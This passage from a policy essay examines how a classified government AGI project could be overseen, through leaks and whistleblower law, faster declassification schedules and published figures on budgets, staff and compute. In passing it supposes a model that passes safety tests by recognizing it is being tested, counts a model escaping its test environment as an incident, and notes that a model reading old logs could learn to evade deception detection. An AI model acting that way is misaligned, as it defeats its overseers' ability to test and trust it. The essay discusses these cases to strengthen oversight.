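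*A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (Benkler, 2014) proposed that Congress create a defense for leakers who could persuade a jury that they reasonably believed they were exposing serious lawbreaking, incompetence or systemic error. Canada already has a narrow version. A Canadian official charged with revealing secrets can argue that the public interest in exposing a crime outweighed the harm, but must have tried official channels first unless she acted to prevent death or serious injury. Congress has tended to favor stricter laws against leaks instead. In 2000 it passed a bill that would have made every unauthorized disclosure of classified information a felony, but President Clinton vetoed it.

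Publishers have much stronger protection than leakers. But the Pentagon Papers ruling covered only censorship before publication, and some of the justices in the majority suggested that prosecutors could still charge the newspapers afterwards. As of 2013, according to Pozen, no such prosecution of a reporter or publisher had gone far enough for a court to settle the question. *Outlawing Leaks* describes a resulting balance in which the government could prevent leaks but not the publication of what had already leaked, and argues that recent developments have undermined it.

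### From Snowden to the USA FREEDOM Act

Before Snowden, people who suspected the NSA of spying on them had trouble getting courts to hear their cases. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government was intercepting their messages, since its targets were secret.

Congress had a similar problem. At a public hearing in March, Senator Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden sat on the Intelligence Committee and knew the answer was false, but secrecy rules kept him from telling the public.

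On June 5, 2013, the Guardian published a secret court order that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, so it could now prove that the order affected it, and it sued within a week. In December one federal judge found the program probably unconstitutional, and another upheld it eleven days later. The ACLU's appeal led to the May 2015 ruling that the program was illegal.

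Within six months of the first stories, members of Congress had introduced nineteen bills to reform the NSA's surveillance, according to Benkler. The USA FREEDOM Act, which Obama signed on June 2, 2015, left telephone records with the phone companies and made the government ask for those connected to a specific person, account or device. It also required officials to review the surveillance court's important opinions for release. Bulk collection ended nearly two and a half years after the Guardian's story.

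Unlike the official checks, the leak gave the ACLU evidence it could take to court and let members of Congress who already knew about the program argue about it in public. Changing the program still depended on the courts, an advisory board and Congress. Snowden also took many documents about foreign intelligence that had nothing to do with Americans' telephone calls, and intelligence officials say their release did serious damage. He remains in Russia, and the Espionage Act charges against him are still pending.

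### What other leakers exposed

Other cases have a weaker connection to government wrongdoing.

| Person | Disclosure | Outcome | Arguable government wrongdoing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | One report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems, sent to a news site | Five years and three months (2018) | Little. The hackers were Russian, but officials had not told the public |
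| Daniel Hale, former Air Force intelligence analyst | Documents on drone strikes and terrorism watchlists, given to a reporter | Three years and nine months (2021) | Yes |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard member | Documents largely about the war in Ukraine, posted to an online chat group | Fifteen years (2024) | No |
| Julian Assange, founder of WikiLeaks | Military and diplomatic files, published online | Guilty plea to one conspiracy charge; a sentence equal to the 62 months he had spent in a British prison (2024) | In some of the files |

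Hale's documents indicated that during five months of an Afghan campaign, nearly nine in ten of the people killed by American strikes were not the intended targets, which bore directly on official claims that drone strikes were precise. Teixeira leaked mainly to show off to friends. Assange's source, the Army analyst Chelsea Manning, gave him a video of American helicopters firing on people in Iraq, along with hundreds of thousands of other documents. The Claremont reviewer thought Manning might have been a whistleblower had she leaked only the video, though the Pentagon's lawyers had found no illegal conduct in it. Manning received a 35-year sentence, which Obama cut to about seven years.

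The longest sentence in the table went to the leaker with the least public purpose, so judges seem to make some of the distinctions that juries can't. But Winner served time for one document that many voters would have wanted to see, and a potential leaker can't rely on a lenient judge. Assange's plea worries publishers because the charge covered obtaining and disclosing secrets with a source, which is close to what national security reporters do. Because he made a deal, no appeals court decided whether the First Amendment protected him, and the plea doesn't bind other courts.

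### Searching a reporter's home

Justice Department rules have long protected journalists' records more than the courts have. In 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland stopped prosecutors from demanding those records in leak investigations, with narrow exceptions. His successor, Pam Bondi, rescinded this policy in April 2025. Prosecutors can again use subpoenas, court orders and search warrants to identify reporters' sources, but they must first try other methods and get approval from senior officials.

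On January 14, 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson and took a phone, two laptops, a recorder, a hard drive and a smartwatch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge bars government from 'wholesale' search of Washington Post reporter's seized devices* (2026). They were investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a Pentagon contractor whom they accused of printing classified documents and passing them to her. Natanson was not a target. The Post warned that the search endangered her communications with more than 1,000 sources.

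Prosecutors wanted a separate team of government lawyers to sort through the devices, but the magistrate judge, William Porter, decided to do it himself. He wrote that letting the government's team do it would be "leaving the government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse". He also criticized prosecutors for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act of 1980 when they applied for the warrant. That law restricts the seizure of journalists' work when they are not under investigation, as CBS News' *Judge blocks DOJ from searching Washington Post reporter's phone and laptop* explains. But he refused to order the immediate return of the reporter's devices, partly because they might hold classified information.

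The journalist Tim Burke says the government also left out the press law when it secretly searched his Google and Twitter accounts, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ's secret search of journalist's accounts omitted press law*. He is suing over the search, which was unrelated to classified information.

Perez-Lugones has pleaded not guilty to five counts of transmitting national defense information and one of keeping it. In May 2026 Judge Porter ordered his release to home confinement until his trial on February 22, according to Newsmax's *Judge Orders Release in Leak Case Involving WashPost Reporter* (2026). Prosecutors had asked another judge to overrule Porter, and that judge had not yet decided. They say the documents described current military movements, including some related to Venezuela. If they are right, the case is more like Teixeira's than Snowden's, although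 a story about a possible war can matter to voters even if no official has broken the law.

These events fit Sagar's explanation better than Pozen's. Officials have as much reason to plant stories as they did in 2013, but going after reporters seems to have become less politically damaging. Even if a judge protects Natanson's files, potential sources now know that agents can take her phone.

### Official channels

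An insider can lawfully complain to an inspector general or to Congress. For intelligence work, the main law is the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. It covers an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress, but not a difference of opinion about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint seems credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can go to the committees directly, but has to follow the agency head's instructions for contacting them securely.

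Officials can obstruct this process. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence didn't forward it to Congress, because Justice Department lawyers had advised that it wasn't an urgent concern. Congress got it in late September, after the dispute had become public, but only because the inspector general had told the committees that it existed. Trump fired the inspector general the following April.

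The Whistleblower Protection Act protects most federal civil servants from retaliation, but it exempts the intelligence agencies and doesn't protect anyone who gives classified information to the press. Later laws and directives protect intelligence employees and contractors who use official channels, though executive branch officials, not judges, mostly enforce these protections. A separate law protects employees of federal contractors but also exempts the intelligence agencies' contractors.

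The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator who learned of a dangerous AGI project could reveal it without going to prison. Few members use this power. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and entered them in the public record. Their chamber can still punish members who do this, and they would probably lose access to secrets, which helps explain why Wyden kept quiet.

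In November 2026 Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House about congressional requests for information on their work and to cooperate with it on the answers, according to a brief item in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. If companies built AGI under government contracts, the White House would learn what a committee was asking before the committee got its answer.

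### Would AI whistleblower bills cover classified work?

Employees of AI companies have had to fight for the right to talk about risks. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that most whistleblower laws would not have helped him, because they protect reports of lawbreaking and the dangers he feared weren't illegal.

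California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects warnings about danger only if the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

The leading U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced with four others. It would stop employers from punishing workers who report a federal violation involving AI, a security flaw that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. Those who won a case would get their jobs back and twice their lost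 pay.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want changes. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they object that a worker might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company responded badly, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The bill also doesn't protect researchers at independent organizations that test a company's models, or workers who go public after other reports have failed.

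The bill doesn't mention classified information, and its protection would be weak in a state AGI project for several reasons.

- It covers employers "engaged in commerce". That probably includes a company in a joint venture with the government, but a federal laboratory's own employees might have no claim.
- It protects only "lawful" acts. Describing a classified test result to a cleared congressional committee through secure channels would probably qualify. Emailing the same result to an ordinary congressional office might be a crime.
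- It limits what employers can do, but the government controls clearances. Under *Egan*, a court would be unlikely to restore one, and a worker who won her job back couldn't do it without a clearance.

The bill would still help before the government classified anything, when company employees are likely to be the first to see what a model can do. Its prospects are poor for now. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). He and Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which faces an uncertain future (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse. The incoming Democratic majorities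 seem eager to investigate technology companies, but the shape of their AI policy is still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### A leak from an AGI project

Suppose a researcher on a classified AGI project finds that the newest model passes its safety tests because it recognizes that it is being tested. Her managers note the problem and continue, so she considers going to a reporter.

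A researcher who leaked a test log from the project would be easy to find. When the government looked for the source of the document Reality Winner leaked, it found that six people had printed it and only one had emailed the news site from a work computer. Agents arrested Perez-Lugones ten weeks after the article that prompted the investigation. If forty people could read the researcher's log, investigators would start with forty suspects, and the project could use its own AI to search their messages. Vetting would also tend to select people who believe in the project and are unlikely to leak.

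Monitoring doesn't always stop people from carrying secrets out of a secure building. Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division, has pleaded guilty to trying to give secrets to a foreign government. He copied them by hand at his desk and carried some out in his socks and lunchbox, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. But the FBI already knew about him when he started copying, because he had offered the secrets by email and an FBI agent had replied. His case therefore doesn't show that a person can take secrets out without being caught.

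Readers could understand the Verizon order at once, but the researcher's evidence might be a few thousand lines of logged output and an argument about what they mean. A reporter would need outside experts to interpret it, and they couldn't test the model. The government could call the log fake or incomplete, or say the project had already fixed the problem, and nobody outside could check. A convincing log would also be easy to forge, so a careful editor might hold the story for weeks.

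Obama announced his first changes to the NSA's telephone records program seven months after the Guardian's story about it. A similar delay would matter more for an AGI project, which could replace its model several times in seven months. A shocking leak could still make a president pause a project within days, particularly if Congress already had doubts about it. But he could also speed the project up if he decided that rivals had learned from the leak how far ahead it was.

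An AI project has files that nobody should leak. If an angry employee published the model weights, the government could never get them back. Limits on outgoing data could block the weights, because the files are so large, and still let out a few pages of test log. But they wouldn't stop a leak of algorithmic insights, which can be just as short. The reporters who published Snowden's documents withheld some details that they and officials thought dangerous, but a reporter reading a training log might not recognize the line that would make a rival's training ten times cheaper.

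| Question | Leak to the press | Official channels |
|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer see what matters? | The insider can, within the part of the project she works on | Often, unless officials block the complaint |
| Understand it? | The insider can, but reporters would struggle to check it | Only with specialist staff |
| Keep the post after criticizing? | No, and she may go to prison | Protected on paper, but she can lose her clearance |
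| Tell anyone outside? | Yes, everyone | Usually only inspectors and congressional committees |
| Change a decision in time? | Occasionally, if the public reacts quickly | Three weeks to reach Congress if nobody obstructs it, and longer to change anything |

Congress could reduce the legal risk of a useful leak without protecting a dangerous one. A defense like Benkler's could cover evidence that a model is unsafe or that officials lied about it, but not weights or training methods. As in Canada, the leaker would have to go to an inspector general or a committee first, unless waiting would risk lives. Gitau and colleagues propose something similar for company employees, who could go public if other reports had failed or the danger was imminent and serious. The leaker would still face arrest and a trial, but she could tell the jury why she did it.

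## Declassification schedules and the pace of AI

Secrets can also become public lawfully, through scheduled declassification. Unlike a leak, this doesn't require anyone to risk prison, and it gives outside experts the documents themselves instead of a reporter's account of them. But American schedules run for decades, while an AI project may replace its best model every few months.

### How long secrets last

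Under the Obama administration's order, an official who classifies information must also set a date or event for declassifying it, based on how long it will stay sensitive. If the official can't choose one, they must set the period at ten years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough to need longer. The existing rules would therefore let a state AGI project classify a test result for as little as six months.

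Officials have little reason to choose short classification periods. An official who releases something too early may be blamed for the harm, but hardly anyone notices when a secret is kept too long. Long periods also spread to new documents, because a document based on classified sources takes the longest period among them. A safety review that quoted one paragraph from a 25-year document would get that document's declassification date.

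Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of their 25th year, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt nine kinds of information, including anything that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, weaken American codebreaking, impair advanced technology in a US weapon system or expose current vulnerabilities. An AGI project could claim several of these exemptions. Exempt records normally stay secret for up to 50 years, and some for 75 or more. Records without lasting historical value can stay classified until the agency destroys them. If officials treated the raw logs of a training run as routine data, outsiders might never read them.

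A request for review can get a document released sooner, but the requester has to describe it well enough for staff to find it. The agency can decline if it reviewed the document within the past two years, and can refuse to say whether the document exists. Requests don't cover material produced by the sitting president's staff, which would matter if the White House ran the project.

The government considers Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons, too sensitive ever to declassify automatically, according to the Federal Register's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Under a statute reproduced by CustomsMobile, a record found to contain such data stays secret until the Secretary of Energy and the agency holding the record judge it suitable for release. If Congress modeled an AI law on the Atomic Energy Act, as some have considered, that law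 could also exempt AI secrets from automatic declassification.

### The backlog

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which usually overrules agencies at least in part, had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026. More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

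Its new procedures, issued the same day, may not speed up the process much. Agencies have a year to answer a request and 180 days to decide an internal appeal. If an agency misses either deadline, the panel can send the case back and give it the same amount of time again (ISOO, 2026). An agency could therefore take more than two years to give its first answer, and a requester who was refused would still have to appeal.

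Older records wait much longer. George W. Bush's presidential library told the National Security Archive, a private group that requests and publishes government documents, that it would take 12 years just to start reviewing the records of one meeting, which were already 22 years old. By law, the State Department should publish its documentary history of American foreign policy within 30 years of the events. Declassification is the main obstacle, according to the department's *Report to Congress on FRUS for 2025*. Reviewers had 46 volumes, 25 of them for at least five years.

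Public pressure doesn't always speed up declassification. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress, has asked for the release of two sets of 9/11 Commission records, a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reports and seventeen interview transcripts. The commission itself wanted them released, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The board was still pressing for both in its September 2026 blog post *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records*, published days before the 25th anniversary of the attacks.

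Much of the delay comes from the reviewing itself. The National Declassification Center was created in 2009 to clear a backlog of 400 million pages. In its first years it reviewed 18 million pages and released 92 percent of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Update from the National Declassification Center*. Most of the reviewed pages, then, had nothing left to protect and were waiting for a reviewer, though all were at least 25 years old and may have needed protection earlier.

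No new executive order has changed these rules. White House-led talks on reform continued through 2024 without producing a new policy, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). In August 2026 the office still described the 2009 order as in force.

### Thirty doublings

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. The most recent estimates of how long this horizon takes to double are 4.2 months, from the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026, and roughly four months, from Anthropic in June. The institute required the model to succeed 80 percent of the time rather than 50.

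At that pace, a ten-year secret lasts for 30 doublings (120 ÷ 4) and a 25-year secret for 75. The number depends heavily on the period from which the trend is taken:

| Time to double | Doublings in 10 years | Doublings in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's January 2026 figure for models since 2024) | 41 | 103 |
| 4 months (the later estimates) | 30 | 75 |
| 196 days (METR's figure for models since 2019) | 19 | 47 |
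| 2 years (a hypothetical slowdown) | 5 | 12 |

These extrapolations are not forecasts. Thirty doublings would multiply the horizon by about a billion, and a horizon of millions of years of human work has no useful meaning. Horizons are also becoming hard to measure, because METR considers its current tasks unreliable above 16 hours, and the best models had reached that limit by spring 2026.

The mismatch would remain even if progress were much slower. If the horizon doubled only every two years, it would still grow 32-fold in a decade, from 16 hours to about 500, or from two working days to roughly three months. Past progress shows the same mismatch. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could handle tasks of about three and a half minutes. Three years later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, an increase of about eight doublings. If the government had classified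 a test of GPT-4 for the default ten years, the result would stay secret until 2033.

### Rivals and decisions

How long a secret should last depends on how long it would help a rival. For capability results, a rough guide is the gap between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated this gap at about four months in 2026. Once anyone can download a model that scores as well as the project's, a rival learns almost nothing from the old score. But the gap is an average for companies that sell access to their models, which lets competitors study them. A state project that hid its models might stay ahead for longer, and its scores would then stay useful to rivals for longer. The gap is an even weaker guide for a training method, since other developers might reach the same score without using that method.

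The public has a separate interest in timing, because information is useful for oversight only while somebody can still change a decision. Ordinary secrets expire after ten years, which is longer than two presidential terms. By then, the officials who approved a model have probably left and the model is long out of use. Historians could assign blame, but Congress could do more with a result that was a few months old, because it could still attach conditions to the next training run.

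Four months is a short delay for a government, but in that time an AI project might have put the tested model to work and begun training its successor. A release timed to the open-model gap would therefore usually inform the next decision but come too late to affect the one it describes. Changing a decision before it takes effect requires cleared reviewers, or a finding that can be published at once because it would not help a rival.

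### Faster schedules

The simplest reform is to keep information classified for a short fixed period, such as six months for test results. Everyone can see when the period ends, and applying it takes no judgment. But six months is too long to hide most safety problems and may be too short to protect a training method nobody else has found. Experience with longer periods isn't encouraging. President Clinton's 1995 order limited most new secrets to ten years and made release automatic at 25 years, according to the White House's *Highlights of the New Executive Order on Classified National Security Information* (1995). According to David's *Can We Finally See Those Records*, later orders pushed back the deadlines and added grounds for exemption, and relatively few high-level records came out. An AGI project under pressure would probably ask for extensions too.

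Tying declassification to an event instead of a fixed date would adapt better to the pace of AI. For example, the project's test results might become public when an open model reached the same score. The order already allows this, and an agency that wants to keep a record secret beyond 25 years must name a date or a "specific and independently verifiable event" that will end its secrecy.

Triggers are easy to manipulate, though. The project could use a private test that no public model will ever take, or claim that the two scores aren't comparable because it gave its model better tools. Also, if the government announces that it will release the result when a public model scores 80 percent, everyone can guess that its own model scored about 80 percent. An independent body could avoid this by choosing a public test in advance, keeping the project's score sealed and announcing when an open model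 had exceeded that score. The project would commit to the score beforehand by publishing a hash of it, as it would with its training records. The schedule would also need a final release date, because the trigger would never fire if companies stopped releasing open models.

Different information could come out at different speeds. The periods in this schedule are only illustrations:

| Information | When it becomes public | What stays secret |
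|---|---|---|
| Facts about the program | At once | Details useful to a saboteur |
| Safety findings | Within weeks | Instructions for defeating safeguards |
| Capability results | When an open model matches them, or after six months | Details of particular attacks |
| Algorithmic insights | When others publish them, or after two years | Methods for which a panel renews secrecy |
| Model weights | No fixed date | The weights, with a yearly review of the need |

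A staged schedule works only if staff keep the categories apart when they write. If a safety finding sits in the same document as a training method, the whole document is likely to follow the slower timetable. When classified material makes up a small part of a document, the order tells officials to put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable, but someone would have to enforce this.

The strongest design would make secrecy expire unless an independent panel voted to renew it, so that delay would favor release. Today, delay favors the agency because anyone who wants a document released before its date has to ask. The order has a small precedent for old records in which more than one agency has an interest. If the National Declassification Center refers such a record to another agency and gets no final answer within a year, that agency loses its claim to keep its part secret.

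The existing appeals panel could not do this work in its current form. In the 2024 fiscal year, agencies reported the equivalent of only 23 full-time staff working on its cases. It also belongs to the executive branch, and the President can overrule it. An overworked panel might also renew secrecy in bulk, which would leave the public no better off, or miss the deadline to renew secrecy for something dangerous. Congress could reduce both risks by requiring a separate written reason for each renewal and by keeping weights and weapons information outside the rule.

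### Hazards that do not age

Some information is just as dangerous after ten years. Instructions for making a pathogen don't become harmless as AI improves, and better AI might make them easier to follow. For this reason, the order allows key design concepts for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction to stay secret beyond 50 years. An AGI project would need a similar but narrow exception. The project could publish a report that a model helped testers plan a biological attack while keeping the plan itself secret. If the exception covered every test of a capable model because the results "could assist in weapons development", the schedule would have little effect.

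Old documents can also reveal methods still in use. A log from last year might show how the project detects deception, and an adversary, or a newer model that had read the log, could learn to avoid detection. This is a good reason to publish findings sooner than logs but a poor one to hide the findings, and it weakens as the project replaces its tests. The government can also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something sensitive, and each release gives officials a better argument for doing so.

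Declassified documents don't always become public. The Pentagon asked Congress in June 2026 for power to withhold some unclassified records about defense vulnerabilities, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. If Congress agreed, officials might withhold a safety report from the public even after its classification expired.

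AI could shorten the declassification queue. In July 2025, the CIA showed the declassification board several tools that speed up parts of the agency's reviews. A state AGI project would presumably have better tools, though it would be unwise to let a model decide alone which records about its own behavior to declassify.

A schedule does well on the questions that defeat most cleared reviewers and badly on the one that matters most for a fast-moving project.

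| Question | Present schedules | Short periods with renewal by a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer see what matters? | Eventually, if the record survives and no exemption applies | Most results, but few methods and no weights |
| Understand it? | Yes, any expert can study it | Yes, any expert can study it |
| Keep the post after criticizing? | Outside readers have no post to lose | The same for readers, but panel members need protection |
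| Tell anyone outside? | Yes | Yes |
| Change a decision in time? | No | Sometimes the next decision, rarely the current one |

A president could cancel any of these schedules by issuing a new order. In her essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lauren Harper proposes that Congress write the classification rules into law, let the Archivist declassify other agencies' old records, and make each agency spend a sum equal to 10 percent of its classification costs on declassification. The money would help most with paper backlogs. For an AGI project, the statute matters more, because the administration running the project would have the strongest reasons to extend a deadline.

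## Publishing the size of a program without its secrets

A government could disclose the scale of an AGI project from its first day, because a rival can't build a model from that information. Disclosure of scale covers the project's spending, number of employees, computing power, electricity use, and site locations, along with how many models it has trained and how many incidents it has had, such as a model escaping from its test environment. It doesn't cover how the models work or what they can do.

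These figures let outsiders judge priorities, notice sudden growth and ask informed questions. If a project reported 3,000 staff and only 40 people working on safety, a senator could ask why without seeing any secrets. In the 1990s, the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood argued similarly to a federal court that publishing total intelligence spending would let taxpayers press their representatives to spend more, less or differently (Dupont 1999, *Trust Us, We're Spies*).

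### The intelligence budget

For fifty years, Congress approved intelligence spending in closed session and hid the money inside other budgets. In October 1997, after Aftergood sued, CIA director George Tenet released that year's total, $26.6 billion. He also released the 1998 total, $26.7 billion, because the increase of less than 0.4 percent was too small to reveal a trend. But he refused to release the 1999 total, predicting three harms in a sworn statement, *Declaration of George J. Tenet*.

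1. Changes from year to year would show foreign governments how the United States rated its own intelligence, since a larger budget implies that existing programs fall short.
2. Foreign analysts could combine the total with press reports and public budgets to work out what particular programs cost and where Congress had hidden the money.
3. Foreign spies would no longer need to look for the total and could go after other secrets.

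The judge agreed that a third year's figure would give adversaries "too much trend information", a phrase the Federation of American Scientists later quoted. In April 2003, Tenet told a court that releasing the total would cause "serious damage", according to History News Network.

Congress overrode these objections in 2007 by requiring the government to publish the national intelligence total every year. ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget* now lists two decades of figures, from $40.9 billion in 2006 to $73.3 billion in 2025. Tenet wanted to hide this kind of trend, yet there is no public evidence that revealing it has done any damage. Officials might keep such evidence secret, but they would have good reason to show it to Congress and ask for the law's repeal. Instead, they have become more relaxed about disclosure. In 2026 the Pentagon requested $50.0 billion for a separate military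 intelligence program, 49 percent more than the year before, and still decided that publishing the total "does not jeopardize any classified activities", according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

A published total does not show what the money is for, though, so readers of The Center Square's *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* could learn about the increase but not its purpose.

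A budget breakdown can reveal much more than the total. In August 2013, the Washington Post published parts of the detailed intelligence budget request that Snowden had given it. The total, $52.6 billion, was already public. The leaked pages showed that the agencies wanted $14.7 billion for the CIA and $10.8 billion for the NSA, that they employed about 107,000 people, and that they had gaps in their knowledge of foreign targets, including North Korea's nuclear program.

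James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, warned that such details could show foreign services America's priorities and capabilities. This is more convincing than Tenet's argument, because a government that learns what American spies can't see knows where to hide things. But nobody has publicly traced a specific loss to the budget pages, and their effect would be hard to separate from that of Snowden's other documents. The Post also withheld most of the budget document after consulting officials. The spending figures for each agency were much less sensitive than the gaps in what American spies could see, and the government could have published those figures itself.

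### Warheads and wiretaps

The government has been less consistent about publishing the size of its nuclear arsenal. The Obama administration declassified the full history of the stockpile in 2010, and the first Trump administration later stopped publishing new figures. The Biden administration resumed publication in 2021, stopped again, and then released a new count in 2024. The stockpile had 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967, according to the government's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA.

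Publishing the number of US nuclear warheads has given adversaries no apparent military advantage, though opponents argue that it does, or that the United States should wait until adversaries publish their own counts. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* reports that the federation's estimate was off by 13 warheads when the Obama administration released its figure and by 40 in 2024. The federation campaigns for disclosure, and its later estimates started from earlier official counts, but a foreign intelligence service could presumably do at least as well, so secrecy hid very little from it.

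The figures also let outsiders notice a small increase. The War Zone's *Newly Declassified Data Shows Unexplained Increase In U.S. Nuclear Warhead Stockpile* reported that the arsenal grew from 3,785 warheads in 2018 to 3,805 in 2019. The federation attributes such changes to warheads moving in and out of the stockpile for maintenance. A reader who saw only the rise might have suspected a secret buildup, but the published history showed how small the rise was.

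Since 2014 the intelligence agencies have also published yearly statistics on surveillance, which the USA FREEDOM Act made compulsory. When technology companies asked to publish their own figures in 2013, the Justice Department told the secret surveillance court that this would show adversaries which services to avoid. Under a compromise, companies publish only broad ranges and the government publishes national totals, which have done no publicly known harm.

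Published surveillance statistics have been useful. The report for 2017 showed that the NSA had received 534 million telephone records, up from 151 million the year before, although it had about 40 targets in both years. Soon after the report came out in 2018, the NSA announced that it was deleting all the records it had collected under the program since 2015, because phone companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive. The statistics didn't reveal this problem, and nobody has shown that it caused the increase. But they gave reporters and members of Congress a reason to ask about the program, which the NSA shut down in 2019.

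### Admitting that a program exists

Governments have sometimes acknowledged a secret weapon while protecting its design. When President Truman announced the atomic bomb on August 6, 1945, he said the project had cost $2 billion and employed 125,000 people at its peak. The Smyth Report, written by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth and released on August 12, named the main sites and explained the physics and how bomb material was produced, but not how to detonate a plutonium bomb by implosion. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the report partly to show his staff what they could now talk about.

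Critics complained that the report would help the Soviet Union, which printed its own translation in 1946. It probably did help somewhat, although Soviet spies had already supplied much more. The American editors made a mistake when they cut from the second version a statement that a by-product of fission could poison a reactor. The Soviet translation kept the statement, so somebody in Moscow had apparently compared the two versions and seen what the Americans regretted publishing. An AGI project could give away a secret in the same way if it published a figure and later withdrew it.

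Stealth aircraft, which radar can barely detect, are a closer parallel because the government acknowledged them before a war exposed them. According to Collier's *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (2026), work on stealth had been a closely guarded secret since 1977. The Pentagon announced in 1980 that the technology existed. In November 1988 it released a grainy photograph of the F-117, which had been flying secretly since 1981, and unveiled the B-2 bomber. The Air Force kept its guests in front of the B-2 to hide the back, so a magazine photographer flew overhead in a small plane and photographed it.

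Stealth aircraft still worked after they were made public. The United States flew them against Yugoslavia in 1999, when NATO lost only two planes in 78 days, though one was a stealth F-117. Publishing the B-2's cost had a larger effect. In 1989 the Air Force estimated that 132 of the bombers would cost about $70 billion, more than half a billion dollars each. As the Cold War ended, Congress and the President cut the order to 21. Congress had also begun requiring yearly reports on special access programs, and Collier regards the system that grew out of the stealth bomber as proof that oversight can coexist with secrecy.

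### What one number reveals

Suppose a state AGI project announced that it had trained a model on 100,000 accelerators, the specialized chips used for AI, for 90 days. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and that the run achieves 30 percent of that speed on average. There are 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the total is:

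100,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 operations

That is more than twice the 10^26 operations above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model, and about eleven times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A committee could ask whether the safety team had grown at the same rate.

The answer changes a great deal if the project uses newer chips for the same 90 days:

| Nvidia chip | Advertised speed (operations per second) | Size of numbers | Operations in the run |
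|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 × 10^15 | 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Blackwell | 2.5 × 10^15 | 16-bit | 5.8 × 10^26 |
| Rubin | 35 × 10^15 | 4-bit | 8.2 × 10^27 |

The last row isn't directly comparable, because operations on 4-bit numbers are less precise and a project might not use them for the whole run. Even so, "100,000 accelerators" could mean operation totals that differ by a factor of 35. A useful disclosure would therefore include the type of chip and the total operations, counted in a standard way.

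Even an exact total hides most of what a rival would want to know. If the project had found one of the insights the Harrises describe, which make training ten times more efficient, 2.3 × 10^26 operations would do as much as 2.3 × 10^27 did before. The total also doesn't show whether the project trained one large model or nine small ones, or whether its purpose was to find new medicines or break into foreign networks. Voters can't learn these things from the total either, and they would probably care most about the purpose.

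The Pentagon's 2027 budget request is an existing example. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, part of which would support a "strategic training core". In 2025 the industry put the cost of AI data centers at roughly $50 billion per gigawatt of power, so $46 billion would buy about 460,000 Blackwell chips at two kilowatts each. This is an upper limit, because some of the money is for portable equipment and contractors' facilities.

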